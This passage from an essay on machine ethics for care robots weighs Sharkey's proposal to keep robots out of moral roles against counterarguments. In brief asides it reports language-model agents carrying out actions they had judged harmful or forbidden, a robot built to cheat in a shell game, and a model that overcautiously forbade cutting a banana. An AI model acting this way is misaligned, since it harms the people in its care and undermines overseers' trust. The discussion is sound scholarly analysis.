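- Schedule the robot's interactions instead of leaving them to chance.
- Give caregivers quick controls, so that they needn't wait for a technician.
- When speech recognition fails, switch to another channel, such as prompts on a large screen.
- Record how often the robot docks successfully, raises alerts or reacts to speech that nobody addressed to it.

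The third lesson would help the deaf user under ALMI's revised fall rule, because she could read the robot's question on a screen and refuse the call. The last lesson would give teams the records to check routinely, by comparing before and after, whether a change had helped.

### Small samples and a researcher in the room

Most of these studies are small. Sorenson followed one project, and six people played with the LEGO. Landuyt defends his sample of 20 by arguing that its value depends on what the conversations yield, not on its size. That is fair for some purposes, since one workshop where people went on typing for three years is enough to refute the assumption that workers will welcome any saved effort. But it can't show how common such workshops are, which a company would want to know before redesigning its product.

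Who is included in the sample also matters. *Human-Centered Reflections on Care Robots* (2026) notes that people from outside the "developed world" seldom appear in research on care robots, so designers may build in narrow assumptions about what good care is. Breuer and Müller, in *Toward caring imaginaries in healthcare robotics*, hope that including marginalised perspectives will make fairer designs centred on care possible. Fieldwork in a Munich nursing home won't show what a family in Lagos expects of a robot, and a team that has collected many interviews could easily forget this.

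Researchers also affect what they study, and Sorenson openly treats her influence as the purpose of her work. Her position is consistent, but it makes her a poor judge of that influence. Engineers may well talk about ethics while an ethnographer who keeps asking about it is in the room. A better test would be to return six months after she left and see what the team had discussed and changed. *Why Report Failed Interactions With Robots?!* notes that ethnographic methods can be wrongly perceived as lacking scientific validity. That perception is wrong when the ethnographer is describing how people work, but it has more force when her own impression is the only evidence that she improved anything.

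Laboratories can also influence the social scientists who study them. Breuer and colleagues cite social scientists who avoided raising problems openly because they feared for their own research, and others who ended up providing services to the laboratory that hosted them. Separate funding, as in Munich, gives some protection. The Munich group also encouraged friendship with the engineers, which may make engineers more willing to listen to criticism but may also make social scientists reluctant to offer it.

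Another weakness of Wallace's study is that published images show how roboticists present their work, not how they do it. The team that published the angle β may have spent weeks discussing what to do if a child got upset. Wallace could reply that roboticists also get ideas from one another's published images. Another laboratory that reads the paper sees the angle but not the discussions, and it may build its robot from the angle.

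For anyone who has to approve a robot for use, the lack of a compliance test is more serious. A model checker can list the events that break a rule, but an ethnographer produces a description, and nobody can show that a robot complies with a description. The two methods can work together, though. *Why Report Failed Interactions With Robots?!* favours vignettes, short accounts of particular encounters, and an engineer could turn one into a scenario of the kind that Dennis and Fisher want to verify. For example, if a fieldworker notes that a resident takes out her hearing aids at night, the team could require that, when she falls at night, the robot puts its question on the screen before it classes her as unresponsive. A model checker could then test the design for that. ALMI's stakeholders did something similar when they turned norms into SLEEC rules. This works for anything that engineers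 can express as an event or a measure, but finding out whether a robot makes a resident feel watched will probably still require conversation.

Fieldwork helps designers foresee more situations, but it doesn't help the robot handle the ones they miss. If no observer has thought about choking, a robot designed with years of ethnography will still carry on with the pasta when someone chokes. But observation can continue after the robot arrives, when its users start doing things that nobody planned for. In the sheet-metal workshop, people were still typing in their numbers three years after the software was supposed to have taken over, and a visitor in the first month could have seen this in an afternoon.

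## The proposal to keep robots out of roles that need moral judgement

Amanda Sharkey reviewed Winfield's robots, Arkin's governor, the Andersons' programs and the agent in Pharmacy World, and concluded that people should keep robots out of roles that need moral judgement. She accepts that trying to build ethical robots may teach people something about ethics, but she thinks limiting where robots work is more responsible.

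### Sharkey's argument and its premises

Sharkey argues from four premises:

1. Some roles need moral understanding, including the ability to read a social situation.
2. Existing robots don't have this understanding.
3. They are unlikely to gain it in the near future.
4. People remain responsible for what a robot does in the roles they give it.

She concludes that people should identify those roles and restrict the use of robots in them.

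Some roles, such as soldier or carer, obviously need moral judgement, but some that look routine need it too. A robot teacher has to decide which behaviour to punish, and a robot bartender has to decide whom to stop serving. Sharkey distinguishes these robots from a medical advice program, which works on information that people have already entered. A robot bartender would have to use its own sensors to tell whether two shouting men are fighting or watching football.

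She supported the second premise by pointing out that every system she reviewed handled only one narrow kind of situation, and that none came close to the moral competence Malle describes. This evidence is now dated, because robots run by language models can apply a general rule to an emergency nobody described in advance. But these models sometimes go ahead with an action they have just judged harmful, so the premise is still defensible as a claim about how robots act.

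Sharkey admits that nobody can prove the third premise and says only that there is little convincing evidence against it. Her conclusion hardly depends on this premise, because people could lift the restriction if robots gained moral understanding next year.

The argument needs a premise she doesn't list, that using the robot would be worse than not using it. She herself notes that robots can offer people things they would otherwise go without. If a woman who lives alone falls at three in the morning, she may have no one to help her without a care robot. But a council that had paid for the robot might then cancel her carer's morning visit. The case for keeping the robot out is much stronger where it would replace a person than where nobody would otherwise be there, and the same robot can be used in both situations.

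Wendell Wallach expected engineers to discover the limits of such machines by testing them. Sharkey is unconvinced, because developers would rather show a machine's strengths, and nobody needs to learn a robot nanny's limits by leaving children with it until they develop attachment problems. She is right about the nanny, but her view that people can usually identify a robot's limits without testing fits a written program better than a language model. For example, nobody would have guessed from a rule about fragile items that a model would forbid cutting a banana.

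### When "ethical" means "safe"

Sharkey also objects to the vocabulary of machine ethics. She would describe Winfield's work as addressing safety, the Andersons' as providing reminders for patients, and Arkin's governor as a military situation adviser. She repeats Noel Sharkey's warning about "linguistic Trojan horses", words such as "humane" that lead readers to credit a robot with kindness and mercy it doesn't have.

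Sharkey worries mainly about responsibility. A hospital manager who believes a robot is ethical may give it decisions it can't make, and then blame the robot when those decisions go wrong. Sharkey holds that the responsibility stays with the people who developed the robot and the society that decided to deploy it.

Some of her new names fit better than others. Keeping somebody out of a hole is a safety function on any view. But the Andersons' robot does more than remind, because it weighs a patient's wish to be left alone against her health and may report her. Calling it a reminder system would hide a decision that the patient and her family would want to know about. People would learn more from a plain statement of what the robot decides, such as "reports a missed dose after two hours, even if the patient objects", than from either label.

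### Can anyone write morality down?

Sharkey's case rests on what robots can do now and what they are likely to do soon. In 2015 the philosophers Purves, Jenkins and Strawser defended a stronger claim about autonomous weapons, that no computer-programmed robot could ever exercise moral judgement. Philosophical Disquisitions' *Should we stop killer robots?* (2015) lays out the first of their two arguments:

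1. A robot can exercise moral judgement only if people can codify it, meaning reduce it to a complete list of principles.
2. People can't codify it.
3. Therefore, a robot can't exercise moral judgement.

The three philosophers draw on John McDowell for the second premise. He wrote in 1979 that however subtle a moral code was, applying it mechanically would seem wrong in some cases. For example, a care home manager might tell a robot always to knock before entering a bedroom, then add an exception for fires, and later another for a new resident who is terrified by knocking at night. McDowell would expect the manager to keep finding exceptions forever. With ALMI's rules, the engineers couldn't know whether their list was complete, but McDowell makes the stronger claim that no complete list exists.

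Jonathan Dancy goes further still and argues that human moral judgement responds to the particulars of each case and doesn't use general principles. Other philosophers accept principles but think a person must already have moral judgement to apply them.

The best reply targets the first premise. Philosophical Disquisitions points out that a machine can infer its own principles from a large set of sample cases, so nobody has to write them down. Formosa and Ryan, in *Making Moral Machines* (2021), compare morality with the board game Go, which programs play expertly although people struggle to write down how an expert plays. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because a Go program can learn from the results of millions of games, while no score shows whether a robot was right to call an ambulance, so the robot has to rely on the opinions of whoever labelled its examples.

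Purves, Jenkins and Strawser also cite Hubert Dreyfus, who argued that a computer must work from separate instructions, which could never reproduce the unspoken knowledge behind human decisions. A trained network is a very long set of instructions, but calling it codified uses "codify" in a second sense. If the word means stating principles that people can read and apply, the second premise is plausible but the first is false, because learning systems don't need such principles. If it means writing any program at all, the first premise is true, but McDowell and Dancy give no reason to accept the second. The argument needs both premises to hold under the same meaning, and these philosophers don't establish that for either one.

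### Doing right for the right reasons

The second argument of Purves and his co-authors would apply even to a weapon that never chose a wrong target. They distinguish three kinds of mistake: a weapon can get the facts wrong, for instance by mistaking a crutch for a rifle; it can carry out a sound decision badly, for instance too late; or it can fail to guide its actions by the right moral judgements. They concede that machines might make fewer mistakes of the first two kinds than soldiers do, but they hold that a machine's actions would still be morally defective because it doesn't act for the right reasons. They compare it with a sociopathic soldier who obeys every rule of war but is unmoved by the value of anyone's life. Most people would be uneasy about an army that deliberately recruited such soldiers.

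Philosophical Disquisitions replies with an imagined case in which a soldier with sound moral judgement picks a morally inappropriate target 20 per cent of the time, and a machine with no moral judgement does so 5 per cent of the time. Over 100 attacks, choosing the machine would mean 15 fewer wrongful targets, and it would be hard to explain to those 15 people why the soldier's better reasons mattered more than sparing them. Purves and his co-authors accept that such a difference could outweigh their objection, so their objection is a reason against using the machine but doesn't support an absolute ban.

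Acting for good reasons matters more in some care tasks than in others. An ambulance helps someone with a broken hip just as much whatever prompted the call. But a robot that asks a widow about her husband every evening can't give her what a friend gives by wanting to hear about him.

Reasons also affect behaviour in situations nobody planned for. A carer who checks on residents because she wants them to be well will go to one who is choking, even if she only came in to close a window. A robot that responds to a proxy for well-being, such as posture, will fail when the proxy is misleading. Engineers can test for this by varying the proxy and well-being separately, without first settling whether a machine can have reasons.

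### Emotions and a living body

People who make moral judgements also have feelings about them. In *A Dilemma for Moral Deliberation in AI*, Jenkins and Purves (2016) call it plausible that robots will lack many of the mental capacities that human moral decisions require, such as empathy.

Sharkey finds a biological version of this argument in the work of Patricia Churchland, who traces morality to the brain chemistry that bonds mammals to their young. Mammals look after themselves and avoid pain, and on Churchland's account they extend this care to their kin, feeling awful when their young are in danger and pleased when they are safe. More complex social life builds on the pleasure of belonging and the pain of disapproval. Sharkey argues that a robot without a living body feels no pain and doesn't care about itself, so it has no such concern to extend to anyone else.

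The philosopher Jesse Prinz doubts that morality needs empathy, because empathy is biased and doesn't motivate people much. Psychopaths lack empathy and are poor at moral reasoning, but Prinz points out that they also feel little guilt and are indifferent to punishment, so the missing empathy may not explain the poor reasoning. He still holds that moral judgement, moral development and moral motivation all require emotions, such as anger at an offence, so on his view a robot without emotions couldn't make moral judgements even if it didn't need empathy.

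The best reply to Churchland is that explaining how mammals came to have morality doesn't show that nothing else could acquire it another way. Malle thinks a robot could recognise a norm violation without any emotion. He also expects it to need less empathy than people do, because it has no selfish desires to hold in check.

This reply is more convincing about judging than about acting. In people, guilt and anger help connect moral judgements to actions. Some language-model agents preferred actions they had judged forbidden, which suggests that a robot also needs something to make this connection, though nobody has shown that it must be an emotion.

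### Artefacts and the people behind them

The philosopher Deborah Johnson argues, without appealing to feelings, that a computer system can be a moral entity but not a moral agent, because its actions always depend on what people intended. Her example is a landmine. It may explode years after the soldiers who buried it have gone home, but it is there only because people designed, built and placed it. Even if a mine could assess its surroundings and detonate only under certain conditions, people would still have helped set those conditions. In Johnson's view, the artefact, its designer and its user form a single unit that others can judge morally.

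John Sullins disagrees. According to Sharkey, he counts a robot as a moral agent if no person controls it directly, its behaviour is complex enough that people have to explain it by an intention to do good or harm, and people can make sense of what it does only by assuming that it has a responsibility to somebody. He doesn't consider current robots the moral equals of people, but none of his conditions requires consciousness.

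Sullins builds on Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders, who hold that whether something is an agent depends on the level of abstraction, meaning which of its features an observer considers. Their criteria for an agent are interactivity, autonomy and adaptability. On this account, a nurse who watched a care robot for a week might observe all three, and an engineer reading its code might see only instructions, without either being mistaken.

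Anyone watching the deceptive version of Walter, the robot in the shell game, would naturally have said that it meant to cheat, which is much of what Sullins requires. But whoever typed the minus sign into its code was to blame. On Johnson's account, the blame correctly falls on that person, while the other two accounts are better for identifying machines whose behaviour needs monitoring.

Johnson and Keith Miller doubt that there is a fact to discover about whether machines can be moral agents. They see the question as a disagreement between researchers who want to establish the value of computer modelling and those who study computers in society. The second group resists calling machines moral agents because doing so distances people from what they have built. Sharkey, who sides with them, reports Patrick Hew's related argument that an artificial agent deserves moral praise only if outside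 humans did not supply all its rules and all the mechanisms that produce those rules. This standard is high, but people meet it to some extent when they reject what their parents taught them.

### Robots that nobody gave a moral code

The argument about codes loses most of its force against a robot that learned its behaviour from examples or text, but it creates a problem for the people who have to approve the robot. If McDowell is right, nobody can write the complete specification they would need to verify it. They can still check the robot in particular scenarios, as Dennis and Fisher propose.

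The argument about reasons still applies to robots that learn if having a reason requires a conscious attitude. Learning may also worsen the practical problem that the argument raises. A robot trained on records from a care home where staff went first to the residents who shouted may learn to respond to noise instead of need, and leave a quiet woman on the floor. Someone who wrote the rule "go to the loudest resident" would at least have seen what they were telling the robot to do.

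Churchland's argument applies fully, because a model can learn from a million descriptions of grief without having a body that grieves. Johnson's claim about intentions becomes harder to apply, because no one intended the robot to ignore quiet residents and its designers may not have foreseen it. But people chose the records, decided when the training was good enough and put the robot in the home. Hew explicitly includes machine learning among the methods that still depend on rules supplied by humans.

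Some writers fear a "responsibility gap", in which a machine makes its own decisions and nobody is fully responsible for them. Formosa and Ryan think regulation or convention can fill it. For example, a dog's owner can be liable for a bite even though she doesn't fully control the dog. One proposal for driverless cars is a compulsory tax or insurance policy that every user would pay for. This would compensate victims, but it would not satisfy those who want a particular person punished, and it would give designers little reason to be more careful unless they bear the cost.

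### Should anyone build artificial moral agents?

The practical dispute is about artificial moral agents, machines that reason about moral matters without a person's input at the time. *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents* (van Wynsberghe and Robbins, 2018) examines the reasons researchers give for building such machines and rejects them all.

One argument for building robots with moral judgement is that they are inevitable, because robots are moving into hospitals and homes. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins reply that a robot can be in a morally charged situation without having a moral role. A therapy dog in an old people's home needs training, but nobody expects it to reason about ethics. They also give the example of Corti, software that listens to emergency calls for signs of a heart attack in the caller's breathing and speech. Lives depend on the result, but Corti only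 informs the operator, who makes the decision.

Another reason given for building moral machines is that they would prevent harm. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins reply that people have always dealt with dangerous machines by adding safety features or limiting where they go. Lawn mowers have guards, for example, and chainsaws are kept out of nurseries. Researchers also argue that complex robots need ethics of their own because they will behave unpredictably, and that this would earn the public's trust. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins find it inconsistent to expect a machine to be both unpredictable and trusted.

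They are also sceptical about robots that stop people from misusing them. If an elderly man asks for a fourth glass of wine, it isn't clear whether a good robot should fetch it. In their more serious case, a woman who has been drinking with her partner tries to escape in her car when he attacks her, but the car detects alcohol on her breath and won't start.

They want a moratorium on selling robots "claiming to have ethical reasoning skills" while academics study the issues. A company could easily avoid the moratorium by not making that claim. Google DeepMind's launch posts for its newest robot models, for example, don't mention a constitution. A ban based on advertising would cover the Andersons' reminder robot but might miss a humanoid whose language model makes far more moral choices.

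Formosa and Ryan agree that a toaster doesn't need ethics, but they reject the step from there to building no artificial moral agents at all. They think safety isn't enough in three kinds of case:

- A person will come to harm if the machine does nothing, as when somebody falls into a river.
- The machine must weigh one person's safety against another's, as a robotic triage nurse would.
- Safety conflicts with another value, as when a patient refuses her medicine.

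They add that a machine should decide only if leaving the decision to a person would be impossible, too slow, too inefficient or otherwise inappropriate.

The first kind of case is the weakest because engineers can build a robot to pull people out of rivers without giving it moral reasoning. Sharkey would call that a safety function. The medicine case involves a real conflict of values, but it unfolds over hours, so there is time to phone a nurse. "Too inefficient" is also a broad exception, since a care home that wanted to employ fewer night staff could use it for almost any decision.

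Their best example is a driverless car that can't stop in time and must hit somebody. The example is strong because no person could take over within a second. They class a simple version, which counts the pedestrians in each lane and swerves towards the smaller number, as a basic artificial moral agent. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins could answer that the car only counts, and that engineers made the moral choice months earlier. Both descriptions are accurate, so much of the dispute about such cars is over what to call them. Settling that would not determine who should choose the rule or whether the public can read it.

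The two sides also disagree about how moral machines would affect their users. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins worry that people who hand over their moral decisions will lose the skill of making them. Formosa and Ryan acknowledge the risk but think it depends on how much people hand over, and that it calls for caution in care work rather than a ban. They similarly argue that people have to act despite disagreeing about what is right, and that a machine in the same position would have to as well.

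Other philosophers have since opposed the moratorium and argued for a presumption in favour of selling such machines. Some followers of Aristotle agree with van Wynsberghe and Robbins that nobody needs artificial moral agents but, like Formosa and Ryan, prefer to consider each context separately.

### Roboticists who doubt their own project

Ronald Arkin has also asked, with Jason Borenstein and Alan Wagner, whether building ethical robots is itself ethical. *A Metaethical Reflection* discusses this question in connection with their research on whether a robot may deceive people for their own good.

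They see a case for giving some ethics even to a robot that does only dull, dirty or dangerous work, unless a person supervises it constantly. A robot that disinfects a building still has to avoid harming anyone who walks in. In a nursing home, a robot that only avoids collisions could fail to notice a resident in danger.

Their doubts concern people as well as machines. Developing a robot that reasons morally would take a lot of trial and error, which would to some degree be an experiment on human beings. The more advanced the robot's reasoning, the less predictable its behaviour might become. Young children may imitate it, and adults may trust it too much, as people did with robots in simulated emergency evacuations. Building such robots may also be a technical fix that distracts from improving how people treat one another.

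Borenstein and his co-authors, who include Arkin, conclude that programming robots to follow formal laws or professional codes may be justifiable, but that there are currently too many concerns to deploy robots that try to reason like humans. This conclusion is closer to Sharkey's position than Arkin's hopes for robot soldiers would suggest. But if two rules in a clinical code conflicted, a care robot following it would have to choose between them without guidance from the code.

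### A harmless job that turns moral

Sharkey's proposal requires people to sort roles into those that need moral judgement and those that don't. Matthias Scheutz thinks roles can't be reliably sorted this way, because in any ordinary situation a robot can end up with only choices that may harm somebody. Even a robot vacuum cleaner, which has a harmless job, could face such a situation if it found its owner collapsed on the floor.

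Van Wynsberghe and Robbins reply that if the possibility of harm were enough, every kettle and alarm clock would need moral reasoning. They are right that this would be absurd, but a kettle can't help a woman lying on the floor, whereas a robot with a camera, an arm and a telephone connection can. The moral situations a machine may face depend more on what it can detect and do than on its intended role. A company that adds a telephone to its vacuum cleaner changes those situations, even if it still sells the machine as a vacuum cleaner.

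This doesn't refute Sharkey's proposal, since people can restrict a robot's capabilities as well as its roles. But it means that approving a robot once, for one task, isn't enough, because someone also has to decide what the robot should do when the task stops being harmless.

The robot could pass the decision to a person, as Corti does. But it would have to recognise when a decision needs passing on, which takes some of the judgement that its designers hoped to leave out. Staff would also have to be available to answer. Suppose one centre serves 500 homes and each robot hands over two decisions a day. At six minutes each, the centre would need 100 hours of staff time a day, or more than 12 eight-hour shifts. A manager under pressure to reduce that figure could make the robots ask less often, and they might then fail to report important cases.

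The operator who answers also sees only what the robot sends. If it shows her a blurred picture labelled "user declines help, risk low", she may just accept the label. A live conversation with the woman on the floor would be much better, because the operator could hear whether the woman sounded confused. Handing the decision to a person works well for a refused pill and reasonably well for many falls, but it can't work for a car that has a second to choose.

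Stopping is often sensible for a machine that is dangerous because it moves. An industrial arm should freeze when it detects a hand. But a robot lifting a resident out of the bath can't just stop halfway, and a vacuum cleaner that switches itself off beside its owner avoids running into her but doesn't help her. Designers need to find a safe way to stop at each stage of a task, and accept that in some emergencies there isn't one.

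People can instead make the moral decision beforehand, by limiting the machine to situations where they already know what it may do. *A case for "killer robots"* reports Burri's argument that a weapon needn't be a sophisticated moral deliberator if a conscientious commander deploys it only where it can identify conditions sufficient to make lethal force permissible. The commander's judgement then replaces the machine's. However, this approach depends on the boundary remaining sound, and a fishing boat can drift into an area that was empty when the commander approved it.

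A home is harder to control than a stretch of sea, because nobody can deploy a robot only in kitchens where people won't fall. Designers could remove the camera so that the robot just carries the shopping and faces fewer decisions. But it would then be unable to notice a fall, and designers who know that old people fall can't treat that failure as an accident. A pendant with an alarm button helps more if the user is conscious, because she can decide whether to call for help, but it doesn't help if she is unconscious.

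The robot could also ask for some decisions early. On the day it arrives, the user could tell it to ring her daughter first if she falls, and to call an ambulance only if the user doesn't respond or her daughter tells it to. This gives the decision to two people who know her, before anybody is frightened or in pain. Someone still has to decide what the robot should do if the daughter doesn't pick up.
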